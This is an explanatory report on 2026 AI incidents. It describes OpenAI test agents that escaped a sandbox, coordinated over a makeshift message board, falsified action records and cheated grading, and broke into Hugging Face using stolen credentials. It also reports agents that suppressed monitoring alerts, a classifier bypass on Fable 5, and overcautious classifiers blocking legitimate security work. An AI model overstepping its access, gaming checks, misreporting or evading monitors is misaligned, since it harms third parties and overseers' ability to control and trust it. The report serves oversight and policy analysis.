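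Each government can test its own procedure more thoroughly than a foreign inspector could. It could feed a false alarm into an exercise, have the model's summary describe the alarm as real, and record whether anyone rejects the alarm and how long that takes.

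## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the attack, and nobody there knew about it until it was over. But staff had made several decisions that allowed it. Two weeks earlier, a monitoring tool had alerted them to strange activity by agents taking the same kind of test. They investigated, traced the activity to the test, and let the test continue.

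### A hacking test with safeguards switched off

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests before releasing a model, to decide what safeguards it will need. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet and from the company's other systems. The agent must attack a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof.

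To measure a model's full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests from ordinary customers. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that customer versions receive, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. About 95% of the agents later involved used an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

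Switching off the classifiers made sense, because a model that refuses to hack will score badly however skilled it is. Leaving out the other two safeguards is harder to justify. A reviewer that blocked attacks on anything outside the sandbox would hardly have affected a measurement of how well agents attack the software inside it. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software from its customer products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even that would not have made the test safe, because a hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack is still seven, and one agent's discovery had been enough to draw in hundreds.

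Many of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had given some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

OpenAI's agents shared an internal service for installing software, and agents that lacked a file for their task had begun leaving notes there for one another. The first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response to what the team saw.

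On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the software service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the internal network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

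OpenAI does not explain that advice. My best guess is that the test seemed a sufficient explanation, since probing a network is normal in a hacking test and tracing the alarm to a known test ruled out an outside intruder. But the responders had also found that agents meant to work alone were in contact and were using a service for an unintended purpose. OpenAI concedes that even on 6 July the importance of this contact was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

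By then the evidence was much stronger. The agents' traffic had crashed the service on 4 July, and the next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, along with changes that let agents run their own commands. OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and reported that weakness to the software's maker, JFrog.

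Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had approved the restart and that its researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

The restart is harder to defend than the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff had only a single alert to judge, but by 7 July OpenAI had proof that agents had taken over one of its services. The tests were already paused, so waiting another week would mostly have delayed the result. Whoever approved the restart apparently thought the problem was a software flaw that engineers had fixed. As at Minab, people gave approval based on an incomplete record, although here colleagues had found the missing information ten days earlier.

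### What the agents reached

The agents got past their isolation and tried to cheat the scoring, sometimes by falsifying parts of the record of their actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

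Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and they collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. One agent also proposed a change to private code under a title that made it look routine, but it never went into use.

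The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used a leaked login to store stolen material on another company's platform. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI did nothing to end the attack, because it didn't know about it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

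### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI itself. The agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face, and worked out that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

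That was nine days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and 55 days after the sighting in May. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

### What the outside investigators concluded

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

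Wijk and colleagues concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Early reports had described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents could already produce the data that counted as proof, but they believed a further check would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. They attacked largely to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

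The evidence on motive is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grading software and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. They were cheating on a test either way, but the motive matters for prevention because securing the answers would not deter an agent that is looking for the grading software.

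Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The agents asked each other for permission, using a system of owners, holds and vetoes that they had developed for shared work. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, it asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The system could be a formality, however. One agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

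Agents rarely thought of asking a person. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases, less than 0.5% of the transcripts, in which an agent considered alerting people to the misconduct. No agent did so. These agents mostly reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. Agents that said they had no way to report didn't look for one, although they had spent days looking for ways around other obstacles.

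One inexpensive improvement would be to give agents a channel for reporting a broken task or another agent's misconduct, without the report counting as a failure. OpenAI doesn't mention one in its published plan. Most agents would probably ignore it, judging by how few considered reporting. But a single report from any of the 1,200 agents could have exposed the message board before the attack if a person had read it promptly.

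### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the attack on its own systems fell outside them. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned remedies, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

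The three investigators had six days on site over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found it often unreliable and too ready to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings on motive, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them.

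These terms fell short of what METR had called for in July, when it argued that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, search the training data, and judge whether a company's remedies would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

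OpenAI cooperated in important ways. It twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data and shared the agents' unredacted reasoning. But the agreement did not cover the decisions people had made, so the only detailed account of why the test continued after 27 June and resumed on 7 July comes from OpenAI. The company has said its review of those processes is still under way.

### Which remedies would have changed the outcome

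The changes to network access would have made the biggest difference. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and puts two independent layers of network control around them. After the incident, it also removed the software service from this research environment. It had brought a rebuilt version of the service online on 6 July, and the agents then got out through a different weakness in it. Removing the service at that point would have closed their main route, but it would have made work harder for researchers who needed it to install software. It would not have closed every route, since in May some agents had reached outside systems through a separate service for fetching web pages.

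OpenAI has also extended its monitors of agents' reasoning, previously used mainly on internal coding work, to the training and testing of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and to call them at any hour about the most severe ones. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI writes that this system would have called its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans, but the company is judging its own monitor in hindsight.

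The 30-minute rule would have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 and the agents read the store of secrets at 14:43, so even a pause an hour after the alert would have come well before the theft. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders were confident in their explanation and could have closed the alert as false because there was no intruder. The rule needs to define "false" to exclude a real breach by the company's own agents.

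The changes to incident response come closest to supplying one. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders saw at least the unauthorised coordination on 27 June. OpenAI is also specifying who decides whether to pause a test and who approves its restart, and it is building tools to halt every run of one kind at once. Had these rules been in place, senior staff should have heard about the message board before anyone approved the restart on 7 July.

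Better detection alone would probably have achieved much less. Monitoring on 27 June gave the right people an accurate alert, and they soon identified its source, but none of them had a clear duty to stop the run. Without that duty, it is easier to let a test continue, because doing so usually requires no explanation, whereas an engineer who halts an expensive test for no good reason has to explain the decision to annoyed colleagues.

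Giving staff the option to stop a run does not remove that pressure. A stronger rule would stop the run by default after any alert on the escalation list, and allow it to continue only if a named person outside the test team gave a written reason. To continue the run on 27 June, that person would have had to explain in writing why agents that were supposed to be isolated could keep exchanging messages. The rule would interrupt some harmless tests. If that happened several times a day, staff would start signing without reading, so the list would have to stay short.

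OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. This would help when an alert goes unanswered overnight, but on 27 June people did answer. Software can also fail to raise an alert. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

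### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He argues that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The state had begun investigating after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). A coalition of 15 states had also demanded transparency from the company, as announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

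In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. He also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knows about.

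The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company learned of the attack. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reports that it found the evidence after its own alert on 19 July and then contacted Hugging Face. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems and the company needed information from Hugging Face to make the connection.

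OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases by mid-2026 in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. They came from several major developers. (The 44 and OpenAI's 80 count different things, so they can't be added together or compared.)

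But a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. OpenAI had contributed internal models and information to the report, so it knew about the general danger before the alert of 27 June. By 5 July it had seen a specific example on its own servers.

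Pusateri's reply is more convincing as an argument about the remedy. An order from this court would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could keep running similar tests under their own rules. The lawsuit could still be useful to all of them if it forces OpenAI to disclose who decided to continue on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, and what each person had been told.

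## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a hacking-capable model to selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, on 7 April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Nine weeks later Anthropic began selling a successor to everyone, with most of the hacking ability blocked.

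### Why Anthropic held the model back

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never intended. Earlier models were fairly good at finding flaws but rarely managed to write exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

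The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from Anthropic training it specifically to hack, so other companies can expect the same from their own models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to join several steps into a complete attack. The British government's AI Security Institute agreed that the model was a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

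### Who received it and for what work

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

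On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### Limits on users, purposes, functions and time

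Only approved organisations can use the model. This should keep it away from criminals and hostile states, but only if every organisation guards its accounts. If 200 organisations each gave access to 50 engineers, 10,000 people could use the model, and a thief would need only one of their logins. Vetting a company also does little to identify employees with a grudge.

The rule that partners use the model for defence limits the purpose. It is there to stop an approved user from attacking somebody else, and it is hard to enforce because both uses can begin with the same request. A company that asks the model to break into a payroll server may or may not own the server. In a post about its safeguards, Anthropic says that what separates the two cases is who is doing the work and under what authority, which a model often can't tell from the text in front of it. (Its conditions for military customers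 had the same weakness.)

The June release added a limit on what the model can be used for. Anthropic sold one underlying model in two versions, Mythos 5 for approved defenders and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has classifiers, like the ones OpenAI switched off for its hacking test, that check both requests and answers. If a classifier detects a risky request, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also takes over for certain requests in biology and chemistry. The cyber classifiers are supposed to block ransomware and other malware. They are also supposed to block exploit writing and penetration testing (staged attacks on a system to find its weak points), both of which security professionals do every day. They should still allow debugging and fixing known flaws.

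This works without knowing who the user is, but a classifier can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Security workers probably account for a large part of the remaining sessions, so this average doesn't measure the burden on them. Within three days of the release, the US government had also learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the classifiers and had Fable 5 identify software flaws that it should have refused to look for.

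In August Anthropic tried a more restricted release. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, but receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't ask the scanner for an exploit, and a person has to approve each repair. The product is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so a dishonest customer could presumably scan a copy of someone else's program and find its weaknesses.

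The temporary restriction on access was meant to give defenders a head start. That fails if rivals catch up too soon or defenders don't finish their repairs. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic had called in the June post for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's seem to have been made stronger by making them less precise, since they turned away many legitimate users. In October Anthropic let some of these users back in, with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

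### One flaw in wolfSSL, from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source library that other programs use to encrypt messages and check who sent them. In one type of message, a 16-byte tag lets the recipient detect tampering. An attacker who doesn't have the secret key must guess the tag, with one chance in 2^128 of being right. Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL let the message itself determine how long the tag was. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2*, the public record of this flaw, an attacker could alter a message on its way and cut the tag to one byte. Each guess then had one chance in 256, so anyone able to keep trying would soon succeed.

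Under Anthropic's process, people at an outside security firm reproduce a flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. In this case, the firm Calif sent the report to wolfSSL's maintainers, the programmers who look after the code. They assessed the flaw themselves, corrected the code and released a new version. Anyone whose product contained the old version still had to install the new one.

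Human review can change a flaw's severity rating. Claude rated another wolfSSL flaw as high severity, but the outside firm and the maintainers both rated it medium, as Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV* records. When maintainers can't fix everything, an inflated rating does harm by putting a lesser flaw ahead of a worse one. Carlini and colleagues found that reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. That is a good record, but Claude's rating was still off by two levels or more in about four reports.

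People can also act quickly. A third wolfSSL flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. wolfSSL reserved a public identifier for it on 30 March, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), and released the repair on 8 April, as announced on the mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). The record shows no rating by an outside firm. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the flaw and vouched for it himself, and the maintainers agreed that it was critical, so the repair took nine days.

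### 5,087 reports and 629 repairs

Most flaws move much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, and on 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
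| Repaired | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only about one possible flaw in six, and Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". But faster review would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue. Openwall (2026) quotes totals for 22 May of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 repaired. Since then maintainers had received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three. At that pace, the 4,458 flaws still waiting would take nearly four years to fix even if no more reports arrived. The outlook is probably somewhat better than this, because repairs lag behind reports and Anthropic doesn't hear of every repair.

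Without the review, volunteer maintainers would have to sort through every finding themselves. Of the findings that the firms checked, 5.8% were wrong, and those counted as real include duplicates and bugs that nobody intends to fix. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Every report also describes a way to attack software that has not been fixed yet, so it matters who receives it.

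Letting a model install its own repairs would be riskier. A bad change to a library like wolfSSL could break every product that uses it. Even a good repair can reveal the flaw to attackers who compare the old and new code. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were public but not yet widely repaired. A person who approves the release of a repair can at least warn the largest users first.

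Anthropic has already relaxed human review of its reports. In April it said it might have to do so one day and promised to announce any change in advance. By November it had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review by the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It also found that many of its reports duplicated one another and removed the duplicates from the totals, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

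### Whether the restriction was justified

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it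 did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

There was a good case for restricting exploit writing and a weaker one for restricting the search for ordinary flaws. Fable 5's rules roughly follow this distinction, since they are meant to block exploit writing and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss.

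Nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented. The developer Simon Willison supported it on the first day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws the project found and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders confirm later that it hasn't altered the record, but not judge whether the flaw is real. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repaired flaws in the public ledger. It doubts Anthropic's accuracy figures because Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more flaws than that.

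### Rivals, and who gets protected

Restricting one company's model does little once other companies have models with the same ability. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, said China may be closer than many US policymakers hope (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

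A head start of a few months is still valuable to anyone who can use it. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many repairs as usual into one release. Large companies can pay programmers to do that, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who mainly got a longer queue of work. Anthropic first committed up to $100 million in use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. Credits can help a maintainer draft repairs, but they don't pay for the time needed to check those repairs.

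It is also uncomfortable for a company to decide who gets protected first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI vets users in a similar way. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic wouldn't name the organisations it added in June. In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to choose, and the number of people an attack could harm is a sensible basis. Repairs to a widely used program also protect people who never had access to the model, but they don't help a small hospital whose scheduling software no organisation with access uses. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Until then, Anthropic could publish its criteria and let someone outside the company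 hear appeals from those it turns down, without naming any partner.

### The June order and the recall of Fable 5

The US government claimed a part in these choices on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. President Trump's executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before its public announcement on 7 April, so under this scheme the government's 30 days would have ended well before the announcement.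 The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, which could reduce duplicate reports.

The order says that its review section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Ten days later, the government used export controls instead. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no way to check nationality. The directive gave no details, but the cause was the Amazon researchers' bypass.

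Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same flaws. If so, the recall took almost no hacking ability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

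An earlier review might not have prevented the recall, because US officials had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But they had not agreed with Anthropic on how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process. The recall also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was intended for. Some US organisations regained access on 26 June. When Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

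## Laboratories in which a model plans and runs experiments

Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 cover some requests in biology and chemistry as well as hacking. A chatbot user still has to do the experiment, but in a self-driving (or autonomous) laboratory, robots do it. A model chooses an experiment, software sends it to the machines, and the model uses the results to choose the next one. A cloud laboratory sells this kind of robotic work to customers who may never visit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that these laboratories need more reliable models, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

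In 2023 Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4, planned well-known chemical reactions and ran them on robotic equipment. Runs have since become so long that nobody could sensibly approve every step.

### From a goal to a robot's instructions

A person can step in at six stages, and sees something different at each.

| Stage | What a person can approve | What that person sees |
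|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the goal and limits | Materials, methods, amounts, number of runs | A plan, before any results exist |
| The model proposes experiments | The batch | A list of ingredients and the model's reasons |
| Software checks the batch and writes machine instructions | Exceptions | Error messages or a simulated run |
| Staff load the materials | Whether to load them | Bottles, plates and a list |
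| Robots run the experiment | Whether to stop it | A schedule, alarms, camera pictures |
| Results return to the model | Whether to trust them and continue | Measurements and the model's interpretation |

Software usually does the checking at the third stage. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system VERID, which keeps a virtual copy of the robot's workbench and runs every set of commands there first. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

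People in an automated laboratory may see less of its work than one would expect. At the Boston laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds and runs such laboratories, a big screen shows a colour-coded schedule of experiments and each robot's tasks, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Staff can use the screen to see which machine is busy, but not to judge whether a planned mixture is safe.

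Robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley make new materials through the night. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert, then logs in and looks through the cameras. An experiment that runs smoothly with the wrong ingredients would presumably not trigger an alert.

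A good record can help people work out what went wrong in an experiment. VERID stores video alongside each command and the estimated contents of each well (a small cup in a plastic plate). When a series of dilutions came out wrong, the agent suggested poor mixing as the cause. A person who watched the video found that dye was settling at the bottom of the wells and that some pipette tips were pressing against it. Unlike the Replit and PocketOS users, the operator had evidence that didn't depend on the agent's explanation.

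### GPT-5 and six rounds of protein mixtures

In 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a harmless protein that glows green and is easy to measure. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and other ingredients. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work.

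Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, and GPT-5 filled in a kind of form that specified which ingredients went into which wells and how much of each. A typical plate had 384 wells and held 78 different mixtures, four copies of each, plus controls. Software then checked the layout, the controls, the volumes and whether the ingredients were in stock. Enough designs failed these checks that the team asked for twice as many as it needed.

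In the first round, GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from, and the laboratory ran 146 plates. The next five rounds used 32, 64, 48, 62 and 128 plates, bringing the total to 480 in six months. The team counted 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, and Smith and colleagues use both pairs of figures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more of it.

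It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and performance then jumped. One of the new mixtures produced only six of twelve other proteins in amounts detectable by a standard test.

People did a good deal in between:

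- They prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients.
- They changed several stock solutions after GPT-5's notes pointed out large differences between identical wells, and tested the new solutions by hand.
- They read GPT-5's requests for new ingredients, asked it to rank them, and bought those that were on sale.
- They repeated some of the best mixtures by hand in test tubes.

Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving each plate. In the first three rounds, a second AI model, told to act as a senior scientist, graded the designs that had passed the software checks. The team then picked from the valid designs at random for two rounds, and used a scoring guide written by experts in the last round. Mixtures from badly graded designs sometimes did very well, and costs also fell in the rounds without grades, so it is doubtful that the AI reviewer was useful.

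Two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws that the team discovered only after running them. On one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. On the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, so the wells produced no protein.

In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao gave a slightly different account of what is probably the first plate. GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number, and technicians noticed but ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. That was reasonable for an experiment with a glowing protein, but it also means that the people best placed to stop an impossible recipe repaired it and carried on. The team then changed the software to reject the same error.

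At five minutes per plate, one person could have reviewed all 480 plates in 40 hours, spread over six months, and would probably have noticed a plate containing only two sugars. Reviewing every mixture for one minute would have taken about 12 weeks of full-time work. Neither review would have been worth much for this project, since the worst likely result of a mistake was a wasted plate. The same unit mistake with a dangerous ingredient could have justified the 40-hour review.

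### Longer runs and wider control

A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has since handed more of the work to AI. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced its system, AutoDNA, in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, which *Nature* published in November 2026. AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument, and its agents write the code that controls them. Ginkgo's staff had not let GPT-5 write such code.

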